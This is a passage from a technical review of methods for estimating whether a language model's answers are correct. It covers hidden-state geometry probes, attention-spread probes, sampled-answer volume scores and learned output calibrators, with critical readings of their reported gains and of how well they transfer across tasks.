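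The probe, a logistic regression, takes the features at every layer and the same features multiplied by MSP. The products let a feature's weight vary with the model's confidence. An abrupt turn, for example, may be a stronger sign of error at an MSP of 0.95 than at 0.40. With the duplicate counted once, a model with 80 layers has 1,600 inputs, so Eusebi and colleagues use a penalty that sets many weights to zero. They try 64 settings of the penalty and keep the one with the lowest AURC on the validation questions.

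Training gives right and wrong answers equal total weight, however rare mistakes are. This suits ranking, but it means the probe's output is not a calibrated probability. If only 10% of answers are wrong, an output of 0.5 means about a 10% chance of error. The paper's title includes the phrase "calibrated uncertainty", but a team that needs probabilities would still have to fit a one-score map from the probe's output to a probability.

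### Nine models and five datasets

Eusebi and colleagues tested nine Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and fitted a separate probe for each model on each dataset. The datasets include MMLU, which appears in earlier sections, and CosmosQA, which tests reading comprehension. In HellaSwag the model chooses how a situation continues, in HaluDial it chooses a reply in a dialogue, and in HaluSum it chooses a summary of a document. The table gives AURC times 100, averaged over the nine models, and lower is better.

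| Dataset | MSP | Probe | Smallest and largest reduction | Models improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosmosQA | 3.5 | 3.3 | −0.2 to 0.8 | 6 of 9 |
| HellaSwag | 13.0 | 10.9 | 0.3 to 5.3 | 9 of 9 |
| MMLU | 21.1 | 16.5 | −0.2 to 21.8 | 8 of 9 |
| HaluDial | 23.3 | 17.1 | 3.9 to 11.5 | 9 of 9 |
| HaluSum | 34.2 | 17.4 | 9.7 to 21.1 | 9 of 9 |

The probe beat MSP in 41 of the 45 pairs. The largest reduction, the headline figure of 21.8 points, was from 50.5 to 28.7 with Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU. The median reduction was only 3.3 points.

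The probe reduced AURC most where MSP had done worst, with a rank correlation of 0.78 between MSP's AURC and the reduction. Some of this is inevitable. DeepSeek-67B's AURC on CosmosQA, for example, was 1.5 with MSP, so no method could have lowered it by more than 1.5 points. But the average reduction also grows as a share of the original AURC, from 8% on CosmosQA to 49% on HaluSum, so room for improvement doesn't explain the whole pattern. Eusebi and colleagues describe the gains as growing with MSP's miscalibration, but AURC doesn't measure calibration, and it can also be high because a model is often wrong.

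For abstention, the most confident answers matter most. On every dataset, Qwen2.5-72B made some of its mistakes at very high MSP, so its error rate spiked when it answered only the few questions with the highest MSP. With the probe, the error rate started near zero and stayed low until the model answered about 50% to 60% of the questions.

Eusebi and colleagues also trained a probe on the path features alone, and it beat MSP in 35 pairs. Adding MSP lowered AURC by a further 0.7 points on average. MSP was most useful on CosmosQA, where the path features alone did worse than MSP for six of the nine models.

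### Answers with the same MSP

To show that the path adds information beyond MSP, a probe has to separate right answers from wrong ones at nearly the same MSP. Otherwise, it could beat MSP overall just by correcting places where accuracy falls as MSP rises. Eusebi and colleagues therefore divided the answers into bands of MSP and computed AUROC within each. Outside the highest band, MSP had an AUROC of about 0.5 to 0.6. The probe had a higher AUROC than MSP in nearly all bands, with the largest gains at middle and high MSP on every dataset except CosmosQA.

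MSP was bound to do badly in this comparison because it varies little within a narrow band. More importantly, the probe stayed well above MSP inside the bands. This comparison comes close to the fixed-score test described in the previous section, but it lacks the shuffling that would show how much of the probe's advantage could be chance.

Two of Qwen2.5-14B's answers to MMLU questions, one right and one wrong, both had an MSP of about 0.97, but their hidden states followed different paths. In the first 30% of the layers, the wrong answer's path already pointed unusually strongly toward its endpoint, about three standard deviations above the average for those layers, while the right answer's path did not. The right answer also covered more of its path in the first half of the network, while the wrong one covered more in the second half, where its path was unusually straight.

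One pair is too little evidence for a general rule. Each answer has hundreds of feature values, so a few are likely to be extreme even if they are unrelated to errors.

### What the coefficients say about errors

Because each input has a geometric definition, the probe's weights show which parts of the path predict errors. For Qwen2.5-14B on HaluSum, most of the weight is on the last quarter of the layers. Large updates there predict errors, especially when they all point the same way. Efficient paths and updates that agree with the running sum s_ℓ predict correct answers. A typical error on HaluSum therefore involves a large late update that disagrees with the sum of the earlier ones.

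Eusebi and colleagues report a negative weight for alignment with the endpoint between 50% and 60% of the way through the network, so paths that align by then are less likely to end in an error. This suggests the opposite of their claim that these errors begin with a premature commitment to the endpoint. Early alignment did accompany the mistake in the matched pair, but that pair came from MMLU.

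On CosmosQA, the weights are smaller and more spread out. The largest is on the orthogonal mass fraction around the middle of the network, so errors on this dataset are associated with updates in those layers that are more orthogonal to the endpoint. Near the output, alignment with the endpoint predicts errors only when MSP is also high.

Eusebi and colleagues also analyzed confident answers from Llama-3.2-3B, defined as the 30% with the highest MSP. They paired errors that the probe had flagged with right answers that it had passed, using pairs whose MSPs were within 0.02 of each other. They then averaged the 100 pairs with the largest gaps in predicted error. The differences were concentrated in the second half of the network, mostly in the size of the updates. They appeared from about the middle of the network on HaluSum, but only near the last layer on HaluDial. Because the selection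 excluded the probe's mistakes, these pairs only show how it succeeds.

The weights are also hard to interpret because many of the features overlap. When two features carry similar information, a penalized regression may put the weight on either one or split it between them, and a small change in the data can shift it. The weights also show only what predicts errors, which may differ from what causes them.

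There may also be no single geometric pattern that marks an error, judging by the weights and the results of Xu and colleagues. In their data, correct answers had larger MLP contributions and rotations on average, whereas on HaluSum, large late updates were associated with errors. These findings are compatible because the tasks and measures differ, but the direction of the relationship between geometric features and correctness seems to depend on the task and the layer.

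### Where the gains were small

Geometric features usually added little where an existing score already ranked answers well. In Xu and colleagues' table, the average gain in AUROC was 0.03 in the seven cases where the best raw score had an AUROC of at least 0.75, and 0.09 in the other eleven. The contrast is clearest on GSM8K. With Gemma-3-4B, the geometric method raised AUROC from 0.56 for the best raw score to 0.71. With LLaMA-3.2-3B, perplexity alone reached 0.77, and geometry added only 0.01.

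However, the method does not always help much when raw scores are weak. On CommonsenseQA, the best raw scores were between 0.69 and 0.71, but the method added only 0.01 with Gemma-3-4B and 0.02 with LLaMA-3-8B, possibly because the answers are very short and leave few tokens to measure.

In the experiments by Eusebi and colleagues, the probe did worse than MSP with Qwen2.5-7B, DeepSeek-7B and DeepSeek-67B on CosmosQA, and with DeepSeek-67B on MMLU. With 2,000 test questions, these losses of 0.01 to 0.20 points could be due to chance, and so could the probe's smallest win, 0.16 points with Qwen2.5-14B on CosmosQA.

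### Spread without labels: hidden states and token entropy

Some geometric scores need no correctness labels because they are based on the assumption that a wider spread of hidden states means more uncertainty. *Integrating Local and Global Entropy for Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs* (Medina, Isufaj and colleagues, 2026) measures this spread by how a hidden state changes from one generated token to the next within each layer. Its score, Global-Local Uncertainty (GLU), combines the spread with the entropy of the token probabilities.

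For an answer of T tokens, they compute the similarity of every pair of hidden states and find the main directions in which the states lie. If λᵢ is the share of the total in direction i, then

S = −log Σ λᵢ².

With four tokens, S is 0 if all the states lie in one direction, 0.69 if two directions have equal shares and 1.39 if all four do. The method divides S by 1 + log T to compare answers of different lengths, and averages the result over the layers. The score still depends somewhat on length, since its highest possible value is 0.41 for two tokens and 0.82 for a hundred.

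The token part, R, covers only the most uncertain tokens in the answer. It multiplies the entropy of the next-token distribution by a term that is larger when the logits are low, which Medina and colleagues interpret as a lack of evidence. With R written so that higher means more uncertain,

GLU = (1 + S) · R.

They argue that the multiplication catches answers that are confident but wrong. Its effect is limited because S is always below 1, so the geometric factor can't double R. Geometry can therefore change the order of two answers only if their token uncertainty differs by less than a factor of two. For example, an answer with an R of 0.01 stays below 0.02 however scattered its hidden states are, so it still ranks as more certain than an answer with an R of 0.05.

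Medina and colleagues tested GLU with Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma3-12B and Fanar1-9B, an Arabic-English model, on six datasets. GLU had a mean AUROC of 0.676, compared with 0.655 for the average log-probability of the tokens and 0.654 for P(True). It had the best or tied-best AUROC in 9 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset. They report that it was best in 13, but that count leaves out two of their four baselines, average log-probability and P(True).

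The gains depended heavily on the task. GLU's AUROC was 0.04 to 0.12 higher than that of average log-probability on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 0.04 to 0.07 lower on ArabicaQA, a set of Arabic questions, with every model. With Gemma3-12B on LongForm, which asks for long texts, its AUROC was 0.36, worse than guessing.

It is also unclear whether the hidden states contributed to the average gain. One baseline, LogTokU, uses a different measure of token uncertainty and no geometry, and had a mean AUROC of 0.574. When Medina and colleagues replaced GLU's token measure with LogTokU's, the mean AUROC was again 0.574. Results for their own token measure without the geometric factor would have settled the question, but they don't report any.

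The paper's other evidence also doesn't show that multiplying the geometric and token parts works better than adding them. AUROC fell to 0.621 in an additive version, but as the paper defines the two parts, the geometric part rises with uncertainty while the token part falls, so they partly cancel when added.

### Spread without hidden states: the volume of sampled answers

Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Uncertainty for Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLMs*, apply geometry to the text of sampled answers, so their method also works with commercial models that reveal nothing else. Their score, Geometric Volume, takes four steps:

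1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Turn each answer into a vector with a separate sentence-embedding model, and reduce the number of dimensions.
3. Find a few extreme points, called archetypes, whose weighted averages reproduce the answers as closely as possible.
4. Compute the volume V of the shape with the archetypes as corners, and take (1/d) · log V, where d is the number of dimensions of that shape.

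If three archetypes lie at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the triangle has an area of 0.5 and the score is −0.35. Doubling all the distances raises the score to 0.35. Because of the division by d, doubling the distances adds log 2, or 0.69, in any number of dimensions.

Phillips and colleagues prove that log V is an upper bound on the entropy of any distribution inside the shape. The entropy reaches this bound only if the distribution is uniform, and real answers can be far from uniform. Suppose a model answers Paris 18 times out of 20, and Lyon and Nice once each. These three answers form the same triangle as they would if the model had split its answers 7, 7 and 6. Semantic entropy, which depends on how often each answer occurs, is 0.39 in the first case and 1.10 in the second.

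They also prove that their bound is tighter than one based on the box-like shape with the same edges, by a factor of d! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to d). If d is the same for every question, this factor shifts all the scores by a constant and leaves their ranking unchanged, so a tighter bound by itself doesn't detect errors any better.

The table shows AUROC averaged over four models (GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B). Semantic Volume is an earlier score that uses the box-like shape. K-QA consists of real-world medical questions.

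| Dataset | P(True) | Semantic entropy | Semantic Volume | Geometric Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| ScienceQA | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| MedicalQA | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| K-QA | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

Geometric Volume did well on K-QA, but it only matched semantic entropy on TriviaQA and did slightly worse on MedicalQA. It outperformed Semantic Volume more consistently. Computing the score requires no labels, but Phillips and colleagues used a labelled 10% of the data to choose the threshold above which an answer counts as a hallucination.

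Like semantic entropy, Geometric Volume fails when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Phillips and colleagues found a related problem when they replaced a model's default answer with the most typical of its sampled answers. This reduced hallucinations in nearly every experiment, but with Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA the hallucination rate rose by half a percentage point. When that model's default answer was wrong, very few of the sampled answers were right. Phillips and colleagues suggest that probes of the model's internal states may be more suitable for such cases.

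## Does the gain come from the geometry or from the labelled data?

A geometric calibrator differs from a raw score in three ways: it learns from labels, it has more inputs, and those inputs describe the geometry of the model's internal states. If it ranks answers better than the raw score, any of the three could be the reason. Adding them one at a time, with the same labels and test questions, would show how much each contributes.

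### Six predictors to compare

The AUROC values in this table are made up.

| Predictor | What it adds | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | – | 0.70 |
| Monotone map of the score | labels | 0.70 |
| Flexible map of the same score | freedom to reorder answers | 0.72 |
| Same learner on output features | more inputs, all from the text or token probabilities | 0.79 |
| Same learner on raw activations | access to the model's internals | 0.83 |
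| Same learner on geometric features | chosen measurements instead of raw activations | 0.82 |

Labels and output features account for 0.09 of the 0.12 gain between the first and last rows here, and a probe on the raw activations does slightly better than the geometric probe. Someone who compared only the first and last rows might credit the whole gain to geometry.

Geometric features are computed from the activations, so they can't contain information that the full activations lack. With unlimited labels, a flexible enough probe on the activations would do at least as well as one on the geometric features. Geometric features can do better only when labels are limited, because a few well-chosen measurements are easier to learn from than thousands of raw numbers.

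The differences in AUROC also need confidence intervals, which a paired bootstrap can provide. It resamples the test questions with replacement, computes both predictors' AUROC on the same sample and records the difference, repeating this thousands of times. A sample with many easy questions tends to raise both values, so much of that variation cancels in the difference. This is why one predictor can reliably beat another even when their separate intervals overlap.

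### Which comparisons the studies ran

Three studies, along with the two geometric methods from the previous section, help separate the effect of geometry from that of labelled data. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues, 2026) predicts correctness from how widely each attention head spreads its attention. *Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) compares a hidden-state probe with fitted output scores, although its target is not correctness. *Do Not Design, Learn* (Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues, 2024) learns from text and token probabilities alone. All five studies include at least one score that needs no fitting, and the table shows what else they ran.

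| Study | Learned map of one score | Learned map of several output features | Probe on raw activations | Features built from internals | Intervals on paired differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | boosted trees | no | no | geometric | no |
| Eusebi and colleagues | no | no | all layers | geometric | no |
| Ostmeier and colleagues | no | no | last layer | attention spread | yes |
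| Mishra and colleagues | token entropy | nine measurements | one layer at a time | no | yes |
| Yaldiz and colleagues | no | text and probabilities | no | no | no |

None of the studies ran the whole set of comparisons. Xu and colleagues found that boosted trees given a single score still did worse than their geometric method, so labels alone don't explain its lead. But they didn't test the trees with several output scores, so we don't know how much of the lead came from having more inputs.

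The geometric method also used more labels. It used the reference half of each dataset as well as the 30% for training the trees, while the calibrators for the standard scores seem to have had only the 30%. On TruthfulQA, where the geometric method gained most, that would be about 650 labels compared with 245.

### The path against the full hidden states

Eusebi and colleagues compared their path probe, which also takes MSP as an input, with a small neural network trained on the hidden states of every layer. They call this network the "ceiling" and report that the path probe matched or outperformed it in 24 of 45 combinations of model and dataset.

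That count uses a loose definition of a match. By our count from the paper's full results, the path probe was better in nine cases and equal in one. In the other 14, the network was ahead by less than one AURC point, which can be a large share of the possible gain when AURC is already low. For example, with Qwen2.5-14B on CosmosQA, the network lowered AURC from 2.40 to 1.91 and the path probe lowered it to 2.24. This counts as a match, although the path probe achieved about a third of the network's improvement.

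The next table gives the average reduction in AURC compared with MSP, in points, over the nine models.

| Dataset | Path probe | Raw-activation probe | Path probe better in |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.6 | 4.5 | 4 of 9 |
| CosmosQA | 0.3 | 0.4 | 3 of 9 |
| HellaSwag | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2 of 9 |
| HaluDial | 6.2 | 8.8 | 0 of 9 |
| HaluSum | 16.8 | 23.4 | 0 of 9 |

Overall, the path probe achieved about three quarters of the raw-activation probe's improvement. It fell furthest behind on HaluSum, where the model picks a summary of a document. With Llama-3.1-8B, AURC there was 42.2 for MSP, 21.1 for the path probe and 13.0 for the raw-activation probe. This may be because the path leaves out the updates from attention, which brings information from the document to the last token.

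Even the nine wins may come more from MSP than from geometry. Without MSP, the path features beat the raw-activation probe in only two cases. The raw-activation probe apparently received only hidden states as inputs. It could in principle compute MSP from the final hidden state, but it may not have learned how from about 6,500 training questions per dataset. Giving both probes MSP would have been a fairer comparison. The probes also use different types of model: one is sparse and linear, and the other is a neural network.

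A learned map of MSP alone is also missing. This matters most for the largest gain, on MMLU with Llama-3.2-3B, where MSP had an AURC of 50.5. Random order gives an AURC about equal to the model's error rate, so if the model got fewer than half of the questions wrong, MSP ranked its answers worse than chance. In that case, a map that could reverse the order would have recovered part of the gain without any geometry. Such a map couldn't explain the whole gain, because the path probe also separated right from wrong answers within narrow bands of MSP.

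The same layers can be summarized in other ways. Eusebi and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji that fits linear maps from each layer to the next and combines the resulting likelihoods in a sparse regression. Like the eleven path features, this method measures how states change with depth. It was not one of the baselines, so it is unclear whether the path features summarize those changes any better.

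### Attention spread with the same learner

Ostmeier and colleagues come closer to changing only the inputs. They fitted the same type of sparse logistic regression to several kinds of internal features, using the same labels. Their own features measure attention rather than hidden states, but the question is still whether a designed summary can replace raw activations.

Each attention head assigns weights p₁, p₂, … to the tokens it can draw on, and the weights add up to 1. The spread of a head is

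spread = 1 − Σ pᵢ².

If a head puts weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 on four tokens, its spread is 0.06. If it gives each token 0.25, its spread is 0.75. The method averages the spread over the tokens in a section of the text, such as the answer, to get one number per head.

The formula also equals the trace of the softmax function's Jacobian, the matrix that describes how the weights respond to small changes in the scores behind them. Ostmeier and colleagues infer that training could still easily change a widely spread head, and they expect answers that rely on such heads to be wrong more often. They found some support in five training checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model. On trivia questions that the model had learned between two checkpoints, spread fell by 0.0035 on average relative to the control group, a statistically clear but tiny effect. They did not measure the gradient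 that reaches the head, which also affects the size of a real training update.

They tested three datasets with up to five models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, using up to 30,000 training questions per dataset. On new questions from the same dataset, the attention probe had a mean AUROC of 0.867 and the probe on hidden states had 0.868. The paired difference rounded to 0.000. The attention probe beat probes on two other designed summaries, by 0.051 over Lookback Lens, which compares attention to the prompt with attention to newly generated tokens, and by 0.102 over a score that tracks how information flows between layers.

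The hidden-state probe was at a disadvantage because it used only the last layer, while the attention probe used every layer. Middle layers contributed most to the attention probe's predictions, so a hidden-state probe that used them might have done better. The result shows only that attention spread can match one common kind of raw-activation probe, which may not be the best kind.

Labels made a large difference because they were needed to find which heads held useful information. Averaging the spread over all heads, without fitting, gave an AUROC of 0.736 across five datasets. When Ostmeier and colleagues compared the average with the fitted probe on the same models and datasets, the probe's AUROC was 0.141 higher. With Llama-3.1-8B, the average was close to guessing, at 0.536 over the five datasets, but the fitted probe reached 0.879 on TriviaQA, 0.858 on HotpotQA and 0.739 on MedMCQA,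 a set of medical multiple-choice questions.

More flexible learners added little. In 17 comparisons on the attention features, logistic regression had a higher AUROC than XGBoost in 14 and the same in one, with an average lead of 0.018. A neural network did slightly better than logistic regression in ten, but with Gemma-4-12B on HotpotQA its AUROC was only 0.650, compared with 0.828 for logistic regression. The gain over the plain average therefore came from weighting the attention heads, which a linear model can do, and not from complicated interactions between them.

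The biggest omission is a fitted baseline that uses only the output. Token entropy had an AUROC of 0.646, but it was used without fitting or other features. Answer length could be an especially strong feature to add. Ostmeier and colleagues limited generation to 768 tokens. They removed answers that hit the limit from the training data but not from the tests, where most of them probably counted as wrong. A token count would identify those answers. Attention can also spread more widely when there are more tokens, so part of the signal may reflect length. This could help explain why the plain average worked best with the Qwen3 models, which write out their reasoning before they answer.

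### A probe against fitted entropy

Mishra and colleagues did fit output scores on the same labels as their probe, but to predict whether a model's confidence depends on irrelevant details rather than whether its answer is correct. In one of their physics problems, the model has to find the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s. The problem has four versions, which give the laboratory's floor area as 10, 20, 40 or 80 m². Qwen2.5-7B correctly answers 36 J every time, but the log-probability of that answer falls by 1.03 between the first version and the last.

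They call such a family of four versions sensitive if the log-probability of the right answer falls by at least 0.5 (a factor of about 1.65 in probability) from the first version to any other. A computer algebra system checks that the changed detail can't affect the answer. The comparison covers 135 families, 70 of them sensitive. They test each predictor on families excluded from its training data.

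| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Words of the prompt | 0.651 |
| Nine output and prompt measurements together | 0.705 |
| Token entropy, fitted | 0.727 |
| Hidden state at layer 18 | 0.760 |
| Nine measurements plus hidden states | 0.772 |

The probe's AUROC is 0.11 higher than that of a predictor using only the words of the prompt. Its lead over fitted entropy is only 0.033, and the 95% interval includes zero (−0.074 to 0.141). Adding hidden states to the nine measurements raises AUROC by 0.067, but that interval also narrowly includes zero (−0.001 to 0.137).

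The sample is too small to tell whether the hidden states are useful. If the lead stayed at 0.033, the interval would need roughly 1,400 families to exclude zero. The comparison also favours the probe slightly, because layer 18 was the best of 28 layers and the intervals don't account for that choice.

Adding inputs didn't always help. The nine measurements together did worse than entropy alone, even though entropy was one of the nine. With only 135 labelled families, the extra inputs may have added more noise than information.

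Mishra and colleagues recommend judging any hidden-state probe against the simplest fitted baseline that could explain its accuracy. This rule is also sound for probes that predict correctness. Liu, Pan and colleagues followed it with their random forests, and their median gain of about 0.03 in AUROC from adding hidden activations is a better guide to what those activations contribute than most comparisons with raw scores.

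### How far output signals can go

LARS, a learned score from Yaldiz and colleagues, shows how much a calibrator can gain without internal activations. It starts from RoBERTa, a language model with only 125 million parameters, which learns to predict whether an answer is correct. The input is the question followed by the answer, with a special marker after each answer token for the range that token's probability falls in.

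The table shows what each part of the input contributes with Llama2-7b on TriviaQA. MARS is a score whose hand-designed weights favour the parts of an answer that carry its meaning.

| Score | Labels | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | no | 0.697 |
| MARS | no | 0.751 |
| Learned from probabilities only | yes | 0.721 |
| Learned from text only | yes | 0.750 |
| LARS, text and probabilities | yes | 0.851 |

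A calibrator trained on labels but given only the probabilities had an AUROC 0.024 higher than the plain average, and it was still worse than MARS. The large gain came from combining the probabilities with the text. One reason, found by Yaldiz and colleagues, is that Llama2-7b gave higher probabilities to dates than to people's names, though it was about as accurate on both. A calibrator can correct for this difference only if its input includes the answer's text.

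Across four models and two datasets, LARS's AUROC was on average 0.14 higher than that of average log-probability. The geometric method of Xu and colleagues beat perplexity, which ranks answers the same way as average log-probability, by 0.11. The two gains were measured on different models and questions, and LARS had far more labels, with about 13,000 training questions per dataset and up to six answers to each. Still, a gain of this size over perplexity is possible without hidden states, so such a gain is not in itself evidence that the geometry helps.

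Yaldiz and colleagues also trained LARS on labels from different models. On TriviaQA with Llama3-8b, LARS reached 0.872 with labels from GPT-3.5-turbo, 0.837 with labels from the larger Llama3-70b, and 0.809 when Llama3-8b labelled its own answers. MARS reached 0.799 without labels, so LARS lost most of its advantage when the labels were poor.

Combining existing scores brings smaller gains. Bouchard and Chauhan tuned a weighted average of scores based on agreement among 16 sampled answers, token probabilities and the verdicts of judge models. In tests with Gemini 1.0 Pro, the average ranked first or second by AUROC on four of six datasets. By F1, which combines precision and recall at a tuned threshold, it beat the best score from each of the three families only on GSM8K, by 0.62 to 0.58, and trailed the best one slightly on three datasets. A team wouldn't know in advance which single score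 would be best, so the average is still useful for avoiding a bad choice. But the scores overlap a lot in what they measure, and weighting them differently can't add information that all of them lack.

The choice of learner also mattered in that experiment. A logistic regression on the scores did worse than most of the individual scores, which is surprising because it could have put all its weight on the best one. Bouchard and Chauhan don't explain why. Beating a single badly fitted output baseline is therefore weak evidence that a geometric method's gain comes from the geometry.

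Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, uses word probabilities to estimate something different, the probability of each possible state of the world given the evidence, such as whether a patient needs urgent care. The method first adds up the probabilities of phrases that mean the same thing. If "urgent review" has a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" has 0.15, the urgent state gets 0.60. Rewording the prompt might change the two values to 0.20 and 0.40, but the sum would stay the same. A map with few parameters, learned from separate cases, then turns the sums into estimated probabilities of the states. It might turn 0.60 into 0.51.

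Dixon reports that these estimates were better than the probabilities the models stated in words, and that they recovered the right probabilities on new cases in simulations with known answers. Paraphrasing the prompt changed little, but the order of the evidence still mattered. The experiments leave out the models' hidden states by design, so they can't show whether those states would improve the estimates further.

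### Accuracy, size and explanation

Geometric features improve accuracy over a raw score, but there is no good evidence that they beat a probe on the full activations. The gain over a raw score comes partly from the labels and partly from information inside the model. Neither of the two main geometric studies compared geometric features with a fitted combination of output features, so it is not yet known how much of the gain would remain against a fair output-only baseline.

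The case for compactness is stronger. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 4,096 numbers each, so a probe on the last token's hidden states can have up to 131,072 inputs. The path probe has only 640 inputs for the same model and achieves most of the improvement. The attention probe has 1,024 inputs, one per head, and Ostmeier and colleagues estimate that it adds less than 1% to the computation needed to run the model. But both probes require access to every layer, so neither works with a commercial model that returns only text.

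A third possible benefit of geometric features is that they make errors easier to explain. A weight on a late, large update is easier to interpret than a weight on the 2,017th entry of a hidden state. Testing whether such a weight also identifies the cause of the error requires changing the model's internals and checking whether its behaviour changes. Neither geometric study reports such a test.

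Mishra and colleagues ran such a test on their physics problems, using 20 strongly sensitive families. Disabling a single attention head in layer 16 of Qwen2.5-7B more than reversed the average drop in confidence, while random changes of the same size had almost no effect. Using the direction the probe had learned was less effective. Shifting the hidden states of stable families along it, at twice the probe's own scale, made only 37% of those families sensitive. The same search for a responsible head gave no reliable result in the Llama and DeepSeek models they tested.

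## Does a learned calibrator work on new tasks and with few labels?

A learned calibrator can fail on new answers in two ways. With many inputs and few labels, it may fit chance patterns in the training sample. More labels from the same task would correct this problem. It may also learn a real pattern that holds only for the training task, in which case more labels from that task won't help.

A raw score avoids the first failure because it has no weights to fit, but it can still have the second, because it may track error well on one task and badly on another. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) found that perplexity with Llama-3.1-8B had a prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) of 0.69 on TriviaQA but 0.20 on SciQ. A PRR of 0 means random order and 1 means perfect order.

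### More inputs need more labels

A simplified model shows how quickly the need for labels grows. Suppose a calibrator has p independent inputs, each with a standard deviation of 1 among right answers and among wrong ones. The averages of the two groups lie a distance d apart. The simplest probe estimates both averages from n labelled answers per group and scores a new answer by its position along the line between them. Sampling noise tilts the estimated line away from the true one by an angle θ, with

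cos θ ≈ d / √(d² + 2p/n) and AUROC ≈ Φ( d · cos θ / √2 ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Every extra input adds noise to the line's direction, and every extra label removes some. The table uses d = 1.5, for which the best possible AUROC is 0.86.

| Labels in total | 10 inputs | 100 inputs | 4,096 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
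| 10,000 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

The last column matches the size of one hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B. Real probes usually need fewer labels than that column shows, because hidden states vary mostly along a limited number of directions and a penalty on large weights reduces the noise. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes with thousands of input features on 800 labelled medical statements. The probes had an average AUROC of 0.78 on new statements of the same kind.

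Those probes ranked statements fairly well, but their probabilities were poor, with an average calibration error of 0.34 over four models and four writing styles. With 100 more labelled statements, Platt scaling reduced the error to 0.14 and isotonic regression, which is known to do poorly on small samples, reduced it to 0.23. Mishra and colleagues note that nearly all the results after Platt scaling were still above 0.05, a common limit for good calibration. But they measured the error on only 100 statements in ten bins, where even perfectly calibrated probabilities would produce an error of about 0.1 by chance. Platt scaling may therefore have worked better than they conclude.

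A one-score map needs far fewer labels than a probe. Ma and colleagues often needed only 50 for isotonic regression.

### Patterns that belong to one task

The angle θ can also represent the difference between two tasks. If the line that separates right from wrong answers on a new task is at 60° to the line for the training task, AUROC in the example falls from 0.86 to 0.70, even with unlimited training labels. At 90°, AUROC is 0.5, and beyond 90° the probe ranks wrong answers above right ones.

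Eusebi and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Azizian and colleagues, *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, which found that these directions are largely at right angles across tasks. The results from Eusebi and colleagues are consistent with this, since the path features that predicted errors differed between HaluSum and CosmosQA. In preliminary tests that left one dataset out of training, their probe beat the maximum softmax probability for only some combinations of model and dataset. They give no figures for these tests.

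Even when the ranking transfers perfectly, the same threshold gives a different error rate on a task where the model's accuracy is different. Suppose a threshold accepts 70% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones on every task. About 3% of the accepted answers are wrong if the model is right 80% of the time, and about 18% are wrong if it is right 40% of the time. This affects both raw thresholds and learned maps, but 50 labels from the new task are enough to estimate the model's accuracy to within about seven percentage points (one standard error) and make a rough correction.

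### Probes on short answers

Stacey and colleagues trained more than 2,000 probes to find out how far their results transfer. The main comparison used Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Three of the six test datasets (SciQ, TriviaQA and CoQA) have short answers, about two words on average. Every probe had 1,800 training examples, and only their source changed. For these three datasets, the sources were:

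- the test dataset's own training questions
- nine other datasets, a mixture of questions and summaries
- MedQUAD, a set of medical questions
- three summarization datasets
- SamSum, a set of dialogue summaries

The grades come from AlignScore, a model that rates from 0 to 1 how well an answer agrees with the reference. The table gives the PRR for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over the three short-answer datasets.

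| Method | Same dataset | Nine others | MedQUAD | Three summary sets | SamSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-layer hidden states | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Last-layer hidden states | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| Attention and token probabilities | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Mahalanobis distances (SATMD) | 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.15 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| SATMD combined with sequence probability | 0.58 | 0.59 | −0.14 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
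| Sequence probability, no training | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Sequence probability beat every learned method in all but one transfer test. The exception was on Llama, where a combined method that also uses sequence probability led by only 0.02. The result also held for Llama when the test answers were graded with Rouge-L or exact match. Among the label-free scores, sequence probability had the highest average PRR on short answers across Llama and Gemma-2-9B (0.605), followed by a version of SAR (0.60).

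Even on the training dataset, the best probe beat sequence probability by only 0.06 with Llama and 0.02 with Gemma. For short factual answers, using a probe therefore risks a large loss on new tasks in return for a small gain on the training dataset.

Of these inputs, the Mahalanobis distances are the closest to the geometric method of Xu and colleagues. The table shows that such distances can reverse direction on a new dataset, but not how well that method would transfer, because it uses different features.

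### Probes on long answers

Answers in the other three datasets average 21 to 54 words. XSum and CNN/DailyMail contain news articles to summarize, and PubmedQA contains questions about biomedical research. On these datasets, the label-free scores had average PRRs between −0.10 and 0.10, so none was much better than random. Sequence probability scored −0.01 with Llama and −0.10 with Gemma. The best probe reached 0.32 with both models when trained on examples from the test dataset, but no learned method exceeded 0.12 in any transfer test.

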